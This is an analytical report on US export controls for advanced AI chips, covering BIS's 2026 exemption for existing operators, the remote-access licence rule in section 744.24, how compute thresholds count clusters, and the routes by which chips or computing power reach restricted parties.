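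The May exemption also makes smuggled chips harder to recognise. An inspector might find 500 B200s in a data centre owned by a Shenzhen company. The exemption may protect their use if they arrived in September 2025, but probably does not if smugglers delivered them in July 2026, and the chips would look the same either way. Invoices might show when they arrived, but an operator with smuggled chips has a strong incentive to produce false ones. An inventory of serial numbers, filed when the exemption began, would have made later arrivals easier to spot.

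### The Huawei licence, 2019–2020

From the start, the Huawei licence was narrower than the May exemption. It let suppliers support networks that were already fully operational, and phones that the public could buy by 16 May 2019. It also allowed security research and work on international 5G standards. It did not allow companies to build new Huawei networks with US parts.

BIS still had trouble ending the Huawei licence. In March 2020, after several extensions, it asked the public whether to continue. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) records 25 comments. The 13 from companies and major trade associations all supported the licence, and the 12 from individuals or anonymous writers were highly critical of Huawei, the licence or the Commerce Department. BIS agreed with the companies that the licence had helped customers move away from Huawei equipment,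 but said it had never meant all of the licence's provisions to be permanent. In May 2020, BIS granted the final extension and told companies to work out how losing the licence would affect them and to prepare applications for individual licences.

BIS let the licence expire that August but kept its provision on security research as a permanent authorisation with the same criteria, according to White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*. Commenters had persuaded BIS that unpatched phones and networks would endanger their users, including Americans. The equipment stayed in use for years after the licence expired. In December 2024 Congress added about $3 billion more to help small US carriers replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE.

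The case supports the argument for a transition period, and it shows how easily a 90-day period can be extended to fifteen months. But because the period had a deadline, BIS had to reconsider the question each time it granted an extension, which the May 2026 exemption doesn't require.

### Samsung and SK hynix in China

The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix were running expensive factories in China when BIS restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment there in October 2022. BIS first gave them permission to keep bringing in equipment for a year. In October 2023 it replaced this with open-ended approval under its validated end-user programme, which it opened to data centres a year later.

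Commentators usually attribute these approvals to South Korea's position as an ally and the factories' importance to the world's memory supply. BIS has similarly described its chip controls in general as calibrated to affect advanced chip production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains".

The open-ended approval lasted a little over two years. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the approval at the end of December, calling it a loophole that put US companies at a disadvantage. BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. At the end of the year it approved annual licences for 2026.

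An annual licence of this kind would answer several objections to the May exemption. BIS would know who held the chips, could refuse any expansion, and would have to decide each year whether to renew the licence. Annual licences work for the Korean factories because they constantly need new parts and equipment from abroad, which BIS can block. The company with the 500 B200s needs far less, so if it has enough spares, it could let its licence lapse and keep the chips running for years, unless BIS can also require a licence for how it uses them.

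## When renting out computing power needs a licence

Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a BIS licence to start renting large amounts of computing power on restricted chips to companies from China and other restricted countries. The requirement applies even if a data centre bought its chips lawfully and has never moved them. For almost eighteen years before that, BIS had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export.

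### The old advice on cloud computing

This advice came from the January 2009 opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated software the same way, so a foreign customer could use a program on a US server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

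The 2009 opinion was about the service. The chips were still subject to the EAR, and anyone shipping them abroad still had to consider how they would be used. BIS could therefore keep the opinion and restrict chip sales to data centres with certain customers, which is roughly what it did in 2026.

In the meantime, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia that they were not allowed to buy. In 2025, for example, news reports described the Chinese company INF Tech renting Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Under the 2009 reasoning, the data centre exported nothing to INF Tech, because the chips stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech received only the results of its calculations. The arrangement would have been much harder to defend legally if INF Tech had been the real buyer of the chips, or if the supplier had known that the work was for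 the Chinese military.

In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had taken what Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "limited steps" towards restricting cloud access. At the same time it published a policy statement warning chip suppliers, including those selling to cloud providers, that they might need a licence if they knew that an AI model trained for a restricted-country company would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance that month also encouraged exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ordinary commercial rentals still needed no licence under this approach, but suppliers now had a reason to ask whose model a data centre was training.

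### What section 744.24 requires

The remote-access rule added an end-use control, section 744.24, to the EAR. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Suppose a US supplier is about to ship 1,000 Nvidia B200s to a data-centre company in Frankfurt. Chips for an ordinary German buyer do not need a licence, so before November the supplier would mainly have checked who owned the company. Now it also has to consider who will rent computing power from it.

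The supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted-country companies. The Frankfurt company already rents 400 B200s, about 14.4 million TPP, to a games studio in Singapore with a parent company in Shenzhen, so the supplier needs a licence. Read literally, the control applies even if all 1,000 new chips are for a German carmaker, because it depends on the data centre's customers and not on which chips serve them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping restricted-country customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

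The supplier needs a licence if, when it ships, it knows of the prohibited use or is aware that such use is highly probable. If the Frankfurt company will not explain how it screens its tenants, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS can also tell a company in writing that it needs a licence for particular shipments, and the company can then no longer claim that it did not know.

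The control covers data centres in every foreign country, including those run by US companies. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, as National Law Review points out. The Singapore studio could therefore rent the same 400 B200s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. BIS wants to stop restricted-country companies from using large amounts of US computing power to train and run models that could support cyber-espionage or weapons development, and a model trained in Virginia could support both. A defender of the rule could answer that US authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to stop, but cannot do so in Frankfurt.

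### The customer's customer

The limit applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company. In the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, BIS interprets "for" to include some work by customers that are not themselves restricted. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this covers customers that train AI models for a restricted-country company, take part in such training, or supply models to such a company.

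A Singapore-owned start-up might rent 1,000 B200s in Frankfurt and use them to train a model for a bank in Shenzhen. If the data centre rented the chips directly to the bank, it would supply 36 million TPP to a restricted-country company. Without BIS's interpretation, the bank could get the same model by paying the start-up to rent the chips and train it.

The case of a customer that supplies models is much wider. An AI developer that sells access to its model around the world will probably have some Chinese-owned clients. BIS's wording is unclear on whether all the computing power the developer rents would count towards the limit, or only the part it uses for those clients. If all of it counts, one small client could put a large data centre over the limit. If only the clients' share counts, few developers would be affected, but the data centre's operator would need to know how much computing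 power the developer uses for those clients.

### Exceptions and licence applications

An exporter cannot use the EAR's licence exceptions to avoid section 744.24. It also cannot rely on the "de minimis" rule, which usually exempts foreign-made goods containing only a small proportion of controlled US parts. A server assembled abroad around Nvidia chips is still covered, however little of its value is American, if the seller knows about the prohibited use.

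BIS made one exception within the rule itself, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The data centre must provide the computing power only for such systems, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. The exception could apply to a Chinese video app that rented 1,000 B200s to choose which clips to show, but not if the app also used them to train a chatbot.

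For everything else, BIS decides applications case by case, without a stated presumption for or against approval. A restricted-country company that wants to buy the same chips usually faces a presumption of refusal, so BIS is more open to renting than to buying. A plausible reason for the difference is that a data centre can cut off a tenant that breaks its conditions, whereas a company that owns its chips can keep running them.

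### Chips that never move

The rule also applies to chips already installed, because BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" under section 744.24 as a transfer.

The data centre near Kuala Lumpur could come to need a licence through an ordinary change to a contract. Suppose the Shenzhen-owned software firm rented 700 of the data centre's H100s, about 11.1 million TPP, and asked for 100 more in March 2027. The total would rise to about 12.7 million, and the data centre would need a licence before agreeing, even though nobody had shipped or sold any hardware. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get the authorisation. The same would apply to a company that bought the servers second-hand, despite having had no part in the original export.

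A data centre could also cross the limit without renting out any more chips. If a Shenzhen group bought a Malaysian tenant that was using 800 H100s, the tenant would then have a parent company in a restricted country. Once the data centre learned of the sale, it would presumably need a licence to keep serving the tenant. The same could happen if a Singapore-owned tenant took on a Chinese client and began training models for it.

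BIS tries to make sure new buyers know about this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier shipping chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need a licence to provide computing power above the limit to restricted-country companies. Katten adds that the supplier must do so in writing. But this duty covers only shipments made on or after 19 November 2026. The Malaysian company's 4,000 H100s arrived in 2024, so no supplier had to warn it.

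### The 90-day transition

The 90-day period for data centres already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies ends on 17 February 2027. An operator that applies promptly for a licence could still have to stop if BIS has not decided by then.

BIS did not expressly define "significant", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees as a real difficulty for operators. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the 12 million limit, and Katten and Jones Day describe the requirement that way. This reading makes more sense, because if "significant" meant something lower, a data centre renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company might need a licence to continue, while a competitor could start an identical service without one.

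| Position of a data centre abroad | Licence needed under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| Above the limit before 19 November 2026 and wants to continue | The operator must have one by 17 February 2027 |
| Goes above the limit on or after 19 November 2026 | The operator must have one before the change |
| Already above the limit and ordering more chips | The supplier must have one before shipping |
| Serves restricted-country companies below the limit | None, if "significant" means 12 million TPP |

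As the table shows, existing services can continue during the 90-day transition. However, a data centre above the limit cannot receive new restricted chips in that period unless its supplier has a licence or the chips were already on their way. Suppliers to operators in Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries generally need a licence anyway.

Katten points out that BIS's preamble conflicts with the regulation itself on data centres serving recommender systems. The preamble lets them continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, but the regulation exempts them. Katten advises operators to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

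BIS could correct such problems in response to public comments, because it issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered them. But the comment period ends on 19 January 2027, only 29 days before existing operators must have their licences.

### What happened to the May 2026 exemption

BIS does not mention withdrawing the existing-operator exemption in its summary of the November rule. It lists the new data-centre control, the licence requirement for five countries, changes for chip factories and packaging companies, and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the May guidance, the exemption lasts until further notice, and a general rule about renting would be an unusual way to give that notice.

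The repeal raises doubt about whether the May guidance still applies, because much of it explained a licence requirement that the Diffusion Rule had moved to section 742.6 of the EAR, and BIS has now removed the worldwide requirement there. But the repeal does not legalise unlawful shipments from 2025, so operators that received chips without a licence still need the exemption as much as before.

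The new rule can still limit what an exempted operator does with its chips. The Chinese-owned company in Malaysia with 500 B200s has about 18 million TPP. If it rents all of this computing power to Malaysian hospitals, section 744.24 does not require a licence. If it had been supplying the same computing power to its parent in Shenzhen since 2025, it would need a licence by 17 February. If it missed that deadline, it could also lose the exemption, which covers only operators whose other activities comply with the EAR.

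That licence might not solve the company's problem either. It would authorise the company to serve its parent, but the chips would still have arrived unlawfully, and General Prohibition 10 would still restrict their use. To be safe, the company would need BIS to deal with both the service and the unlawful arrival of the chips in the same decision.

### The claim that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals

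BIS's claim that the 2023 headquarters test already covered some large rentals depends on a broad reading of the words "for an entity". Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that this control "has never been limited" to cases where the restricted company receives the chips or is their end user. BIS reads it as also covering chips exported on such a company's behalf, for example when the company is the real buyer or the main remote user.

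If a Shenzhen company pays a Singapore broker to buy servers for it, most people would say the servers are for the Shenzhen company, whatever address is on the box. It is harder to say this when the company rents computing power, because a data centre usually buys chips for its own business and its biggest tenant may leave after a year. Lawyers had generally understood that such rentals were allowed. Wiley states flatly that US export controls did not bar them before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

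BIS's best answer is that the old opinions concerned the rental itself, while the 2023 rule concerned the earlier shipment of chips. A supplier that delivered 2,000 chips to a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant could have broken the rule even if the data centre exported nothing to that tenant. If BIS is right, the legality of a deal like INF Tech's in Indonesia would depend on how much of the data centre the Chinese company used and what the supplier knew when it shipped the chips.

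Some operators may have to disclose a possible past violation when they apply for a licence. Suppose a data centre has been renting 60% of its computing power to a Chinese company, and the total is above 12 million TPP. To continue after February, it must apply for a licence and describe an arrangement that BIS may regard as a violation dating back to 2023. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before following BIS's advice to self-report.

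### Whether BIS has the authority

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS controls exports, reexports and transfers of items. The agency's case for section 744.24 is strongest when a supplier ships new chips, because the shipment is an export and BIS has long required exporters to consider how their goods will be used.

A change of use at an existing data centre is more debatable. BIS can point to the definition of a transfer, but an operator could reply that the chips still run other people's calculations, as they always have, and that only the customer has changed. On that view, BIS is regulating the service it said in 2009 was outside the EAR.

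BIS has the weakest legal basis for requiring a licence when a data centre keeps serving the same customer on the same chips. This may be why it threatens such operators with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly has the power to impose, but does not say that continuing the service would itself be a violation.

Opponents can also point to BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. According to Carnegie Endowment, the House passed a first version in 2024 as part of a package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and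 Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. Industry groups and foreign governments have objected to giving BIS such broad power over an international service.

Agencies often support laws that would remove doubt about a power they already have, so BIS's support for the bill is weak evidence for opponents who argue that it lacked this authority. Congress's failure to pass a bill is also weak evidence of what an older law means. The bill would also go further than the November rule. For example, it would probably let BIS control rentals in US data centres, which section 744.24 does not cover.

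These arguments would be difficult to test in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that people normally use to challenge federal rules. A data-centre company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the bill, but the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about six weeks before existing operators must have their licences. If the Senate does not act by then, the sponsors will have to start again in both houses.

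## How compute thresholds count a cluster

BIS has used four figures to decide when a data centre deserves attention: the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP in section 744.24, an annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP, a 50% share of a site's computing power, and 10 megawatts of electricity. They measure different things, so a cluster can be far above one and well below another.

### What each figure measures

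The 26.9 million figure comes from the repealed AI Diffusion Rule and counts shipments. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence exception that let suppliers send up to that amount, equal to 1,699 H100s, to any one final recipient in a calendar year, in any number of consignments. A company could have taken 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January, because the allowance reset each year and did not count chips the company already had.

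Section 744.24 counts the access that a data centre gives to companies from restricted countries, regardless of who sold the chips or when they arrived. A site with 100,000 H100s and no such customers has a count of zero. A site that has contracted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Shenzhen company next year is already over the limit, because future service counts.

WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much. The old allowance was larger, but it applied to everything a company received, including chips for purely local customers. A German operator that bought 5,000 H100s in one year would have far exceeded that allowance, but would be far below the new limit if it rented them all to German firms.

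BIS interprets the 2023 headquarters test using a 50% threshold, which applies to the main remote user's share of a data centre's total computing power. The data centre can be any size, so a user can exceed the threshold at a site with sixteen chips.

BIS's phrase "total compute" leaves some doubt about whether a tenant's share is measured against all installed chips or only those in use. Suppose a tenant rents 8,000 of a site's 20,000 H100s while 5,000 others stand idle. The tenant has 40% of the installed chips but 53% of the chips in use. Holland & Knight quotes the November rule's preamble as referring to the data centre's "computing capacity", which suggests that idle chips count towards the total.

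The 10-megawatt figure in the May 2025 guidance measures electricity, and exceeding it never created a licence requirement. Nvidia rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so after allowing for cooling, 10 megawatts would run roughly 7,000 H100s. That is about nine times as many as the November limit allows restricted-country companies to use at one site. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that limit, and they need only about one megawatt, so a supplier that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many of the rentals that now need a licence.

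| Figure | What BIS counts | Approximate size in H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.9 million TPP a year (Diffusion Rule, repealed) | Chips shipped to one recipient | 1,699 | The supplier could no longer use the exception |
| 12 million aggregate TPP (section 744.24) | Access supplied to restricted-country companies | 758 | A licence is necessary |
| 50% of computing power (BIS's reading of the 2023 test) | The main remote user's share of a site | Any number | A licence is necessary to ship the chips |
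| 10 megawatts (May 2025 guidance) | The site's power supply | 7,000 | The supplier should ask more questions |

### The limit in hardware

BIS did not convert 12 million TPP into numbers of chips, but National Law Review did. A cluster exceeds the limit with 758 H100s, which need 95 eight-chip servers, or with 334 B200s, 223 B300s or 574 of AMD's MI325X chips. Many operators now buy whole racks. Four Nvidia GB200 racks, each with 72 B200 chips, come to about 10.4 million TPP, so it takes a fifth to exceed the limit. It takes only four of the newer GB300 racks, which hold 72 B300s each.

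A single chip can take a cluster over the limit. Under the TPP formula, 757 H100s total 11,984,824 and 758 total 12,000,656, so an operator close to the limit needs exact figures. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide for companies that rent computing power abroad, warns against using advertised peak speeds or approximate numbers found online. Nvidia, for example, also advertises the H100's speed with "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the figure. An operator that used the doubled figure in the formula would think it had reached the limit at 379 chips instead of 758.

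Even an exact TPP is a rough guide to what a chip can do. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, so it can usually run a large AI model more quickly. A tenant with 757 H200s can therefore usually do more useful work than one with 757 H100s, although both are below the limit.

### Three clusters compared

The 12 million limit and the 50% test can give opposite results for the same site. The following sites are all in Germany, where chips for an ordinary buyer need no licence, and all their restricted-country tenants have parent companies in China.

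| H100s at the site | Chinese-owned tenants | TPP supplied to them | Over 12 million? | Over 50% of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | One, with 8,000 | 126.7 million | Yes | No (40%) |
| 500 | One, with all 500 | 7.9 million | No | Yes (100%) |
| 2,000 | Two unrelated firms, with 700 each | 11.1 million each, 22.2 million together | Unresolved | Probably not (35% each) |

At the largest site, the tenant has more than ten times the computing power that section 744.24 allows without a licence. Neither test covered it before 19 November 2026, because other customers used most of the site. The operator therefore has no past violation to report on this ground, but needs a licence to continue.

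At the 500-chip site, by contrast, the tenant is well below 12 million TPP, but if the supplier knew about the arrangement when it shipped the chips, BIS could say that it shipped them "for" the tenant and needed a licence. The smaller rental might even face the stricter review, because BIS could treat chips bought for a single Chinese tenant like a direct sale, for which it refuses licences by default.

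The 50% test is meant to detect disguised purchases, in which a data centre buys chips that are really for someone else. These purchases can be small. Section 744.24 covers how much computing power a company gets, whether or not anyone bought the chips for that company.

For the site with two tenants, the answer depends on whether the operator must add the tenants' chips together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly resolve this, and AnJie Broad also treats it as open. BIS's preamble is inconsistent, referring in one passage to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies".

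Counting each customer separately better fits the rule's purpose. BIS wants to prevent access on a scale that can train or run advanced models, and two unrelated companies with 700 chips each cannot train one model unless they cooperate. But if the companies have the same owner, the owner could easily combine their work. Katten advises operators to track computing power by customer group, which would count such companies as one customer.

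Operators often cannot tell whether two tenants are related, so a restricted-country company could avoid the threshold by renting through firms that appear independent. Adding all tenants' compute together would guard against this, but it could have harsh results. A cloud provider that rented 40 H100s to each of twenty Chinese start-ups would supply 12.7 million TPP in total and need a licence, although none of the start-ups could do much with its share. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry raise the counting method with BIS in public comments. Until BIS answers, an operator that wants to be safe has to add all its tenants together.

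The same question could arise under the 50% test, since the two tenants together have 70% of the site. For that test, BIS described the exclusive or primary user as "an entity of concern", which more naturally means one company.

### Linked data centres

A tenant that wants more than 757 H100s might try renting 600 in Frankfurt and 600 in Warsaw. Each site would supply 9.5 million TPP. BIS tried to prevent this by applying the limit to access at one data centre or across "linked data centers". If the two sites are linked, the total is 19 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

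According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, linked data centres are facilities whose physical or digital network connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads (sending each job to whichever site has room) and replicating data (keeping the same files at each site). Software that manages the sites as one pool of chips is enough to link them, even without a dedicated cable.

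AnJie Broad explains that whether sites count together depends on how the network is built and whether the operator can schedule work across it. Belonging to the same corporate group or having a business partnership is not enough. A company with forty separate data centres could therefore have forty compute totals, while a large cloud provider that lets customers move work freely between regions is much more likely to have one.

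Law firms describe the definition of linked sites slightly differently. Katten says the sites share resources, balance workloads "or" replicate data, while other firms use "and". Under the "or" reading, two data centres that only stored each other's backups would be linked, even if they never shared a computation. The stricter "and" reading fits better with BIS's requirement that the sites work "as a unified whole".

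Counting linked sites as one cluster should work reasonably well for training a large model, because a tenant needs that kind of link to use both sites for one training run. An operator could cut the link to stay below the limit, but the tenant would then have two clusters of 600 chips that could not easily train a model together.

Splitting helps much more when the sites do not need to be connected. Answering users' questions with a trained model consists of many small jobs, each of which can run at any site. A Shenzhen company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, 7,000 in all, and each operator would count 11.1 million TPP. The company's own software could then send each question to the least busy site. This arguably balances workloads across the ten sites, but the operators did not build the system and may not know it exists. A supplier that has made proper checks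 and found no sign of the system would not have the knowledge that section 744.24 requires.

### Recommender systems

The exception for commercial recommender systems depends on how the chips are used and has no size limit, so a Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s (about 79 million TPP) in Germany to choose which products to show its shoppers.

Under the definition Holland & Knight quotes, a recommender system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content, based on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. According to AnJie Broad, the supplier has to send BIS the restricted-country company's name, the total TPP provided to or for it, and evidence from customer checks that the company uses the access only for a recommender system.

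A system must meet the definition in both its design and its use. If the retailer adapted a general language model to read reviews and rank products, the system would fail because the model wasn't designed exclusively for recommendation. A ranking model built from scratch would fail if the retailer also used it to detect fraud. A system that wrote a caption under each product it recommended would also be disqualified, because it would be generating text. Shopping apps increasingly combine ranking with generated text, so a retailer might have to run the two on separate chips, or even in separate data centres.

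It is unclear whether using separate chips would be enough for the exception to apply. Suppose the retailer rents 5,000 H100s for ranking and 300 more for a customer-service chatbot. If the exception applies to each block of chips, only the chatbot's 4.7 million TPP counts and no licence is necessary. If all of the retailer's access must be for recommender systems, the exception does not apply and the full 83.9 million TPP counts. Holland & Knight describe the exception as covering computing power provided exclusively for recommender systems, which fits the first reading. WilmerHale describe a data centre that provides computing power only for such systems, which is closer to the second. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists the details of the exception among the questions that BIS still has to settle.

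The exception is also part of section 744.24 and does not obviously extend to the headquarters test. A retailer that rented more than half of a site might therefore be exempt from the 12 million limit but still count as the company for which the supplier shipped the chips.

### A limit on speed

Because TPP measures speed, the 12 million limit does not restrict how long a company can use its chips. A tenant with 757 H100s can run them continuously until its contract ends.

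In a year, 757 chips provide 757 × 8,760 = 6.63 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. If the chips average 30% of their peak speed, as in the earlier calculation for the 500 B200s, the total is:

757 × 989.5 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.3 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations

At that rate, the tenant would take about seventeen months to reach the EU AI Act's mark of 10²⁵ operations.

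The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its DeepSeek-V3 model in about 2.79 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At that size, the training took roughly two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. DeepSeek's cluster therefore had a total of about 32.4 million TPP, nearly three times the present limit.

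The tenant with 757 H100s could do the same amount of computing in about five months, assuming the work divided equally well among fewer chips. It could do so more than twice in a year without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs, so creating such a model from nothing would take more computing. The leading models of 2026 are also far more capable than DeepSeek-V3. The comparison still suggests that the limit mainly delays developers, which matters less to a company adapting an existing model than to one racing to train a new one.

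BIS could have limited GPU-hours instead, which would treat short bursts of work more fairly. A Chinese-owned film studio that rented 1,000 H100s for a weekend would use 48,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what the 757 chips provide in a year, but only the rental exceeds the limit BIS chose.

A limit on total use is hard for suppliers to apply, because they must decide whether they need a licence before they ship, when nobody knows how many hours a tenant will use. The size of a contract is easier to establish. Operators are better placed to count hours, since many already charge by the hour. A limit on total use would therefore probably work better as a condition in an operator's licence than as the test for whether a supplier needs one.

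### Adding chips to an exempt site

Counting becomes harder when an operator that relies on the May 2026 exemption wants to expand. For example, a German operator might have bought 600 H100s in 2024 and rented all of them to a Shenzhen company ever since. On BIS's reading of the 2023 test, the supplier may have needed a licence, and if so, the operator may need the exemption to keep using the chips. The operator might now order 1,000 more H100s for German customers.

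The 600 old chips supply 9.5 million TPP to the Shenzhen company. If the new chips really are for German customers, that total does not change and section 744.24 does not require a licence. If the Shenzhen company is to have 200 of them, the total rises to 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. This assumes that exempt chips count towards the limit. The exemption does not address this, but the wording of section 744.24 supports counting them, because it concerns the access a data centre provides, not how it got its chips.

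Counting the old chips avoids favouring operators with chips of doubtful legality. The operator could object that BIS told it to carry on, and that the count makes it harder to grow because of something BIS had agreed to overlook. If the old chips were left out, though, it could supply its Chinese tenant with 9.5 million TPP from them and almost 12 million from new ones, while a competitor whose chips had all arrived lawfully would have to stop at 12 million. Leaving them out would also give operators a reason to claim that recent purchases were old ones.

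Counting the old chips requires the new supplier to find out about equipment it did not sell. The operator may be reluctant to describe chips that BIS might regard as unlawfully supplied, but if it refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. BIS could avoid this problem by recording the TPP of each exempt installation once and letting the operator show that figure to suppliers.

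The record would need to be in TPP, because counting chips would miss upgrades. If the operator replaced its 600 H100s with 600 B300s, the number of chips would stay the same but their computing power would more than triple, to 32.4 million TPP. Chips in storage should not count until the operator switches them on, because nobody can use them before then.

Under the 50% test, however, installing the 1,000 new chips for German customers lowers the Shenzhen company's share from 100% to 37.5%, although the company keeps all its computing power. The lower share would not undo any violation in 2024, because BIS's test concerns the earlier shipment. But it could help with later orders, and an operator could keep a large Chinese tenant below half of the site by continuing to build.

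## How chips and computing power reach parties a licence does not cover

A limit on computing power works only if someone knows where the chips are and who is using them. A company from a restricted country can get round a licence in five ways. It can have chips shipped onward from a country where they were legal to buy, or buy them through a firm whose real owner is hidden. It can also use chips it does not own by renting them through an intermediary, moving into a data centre that bought them for other tenants, or paying a permitted customer to train a model for it. All five count as diversion, but they leave different evidence, and some were lawful until recently.

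### Chips shipped onward

US prosecutors treat unlicensed shipments from a country like Malaysia to China as smuggling. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports charges against 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

In one of the largest alleged schemes, prosecutors say the co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro used a Southeast Asian company and a "rotating cast" of brokers to get the company's servers to China, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). The analyst Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Before shipping, a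 supplier could have calculated that they would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The paperwork for the first sale usually looks normal, because the buyer is in a country that is allowed to receive the chips. Evidence of diversion tends to turn up later, in China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to a Shanghai data centre. A local company had pledged the rack to a bank as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the bank's filing gave its serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who had bought it or when.

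Another company at the site received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs record listed the goods as "storage chassis", but each cost $264,108 and had the product code for computing servers.

Companies in China have little reason to hide such chips from their banks. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* points out that receiving them is legal there, and that the sellers and shippers break US rules. An H200 in Shanghai may have arrived lawfully, because BIS has been able to license H200 sales to China since January 2026. Blackwell chips have always needed a licence, and President Trump has said he does not want China to have them for now.

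### Buyers with hidden owners

If a company in Malaysia has an ultimate parent in Shenzhen, selling it restricted chips without a licence is illegal, even if the company conceals the parent. Company registers, loan agreements and office leases can expose the connection, but a register lists shareholders and may not show who supplied the money.

The law is less clear when a Chinese company finances the hardware without owning shares. The headquarters test does not cover lenders, but BIS could argue that the supplier exported the chips "for" the lender. The operator could reply that cloud customers often pay in advance to secure scarce chips, and that a large deposit does not make a customer the owner.

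### Computing power without the hardware

A Chinese company that rents through a Singapore reseller may not appear in the data centre's records. The contract, invoices and payments name the reseller, and only the reseller's books identify the actual customer. This arrangement was generally lawful until November 2026. The 12 million TPP limit now applies to it too, but BIS would still have to show that the supplier or operator knew, or should have realised, who the actual customer was.

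The supplier's file records the customers the operator had, or expected, on the day the chips shipped, so it may mislead after a permitted site changes its tenants, even if it is accurate. No customs form records the change, so the evidence is in the operator's leases and service contracts. Such a change was generally lawful before 19 November 2026, but it now needs a licence if it takes the site over the limit. If the operator had already agreed to rent most of the site to a Chinese company when it ordered the chips, BIS could say the chips were for that company from the start.

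Training a model for somebody else leaves the least evidence. The data centre's operator sees a permitted customer running an ordinary training job. The customer can then send the model's weights anywhere, in a file that might be smaller than a terabyte even for a very large model. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the analyst Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. BIS now counts training for a restricted-country company towards the 12 million limit, but only by interpretation, so an operator could dispute such a case more easily than one in which the company rents the chips itself. Below the limit, the arrangement is generally lawful.

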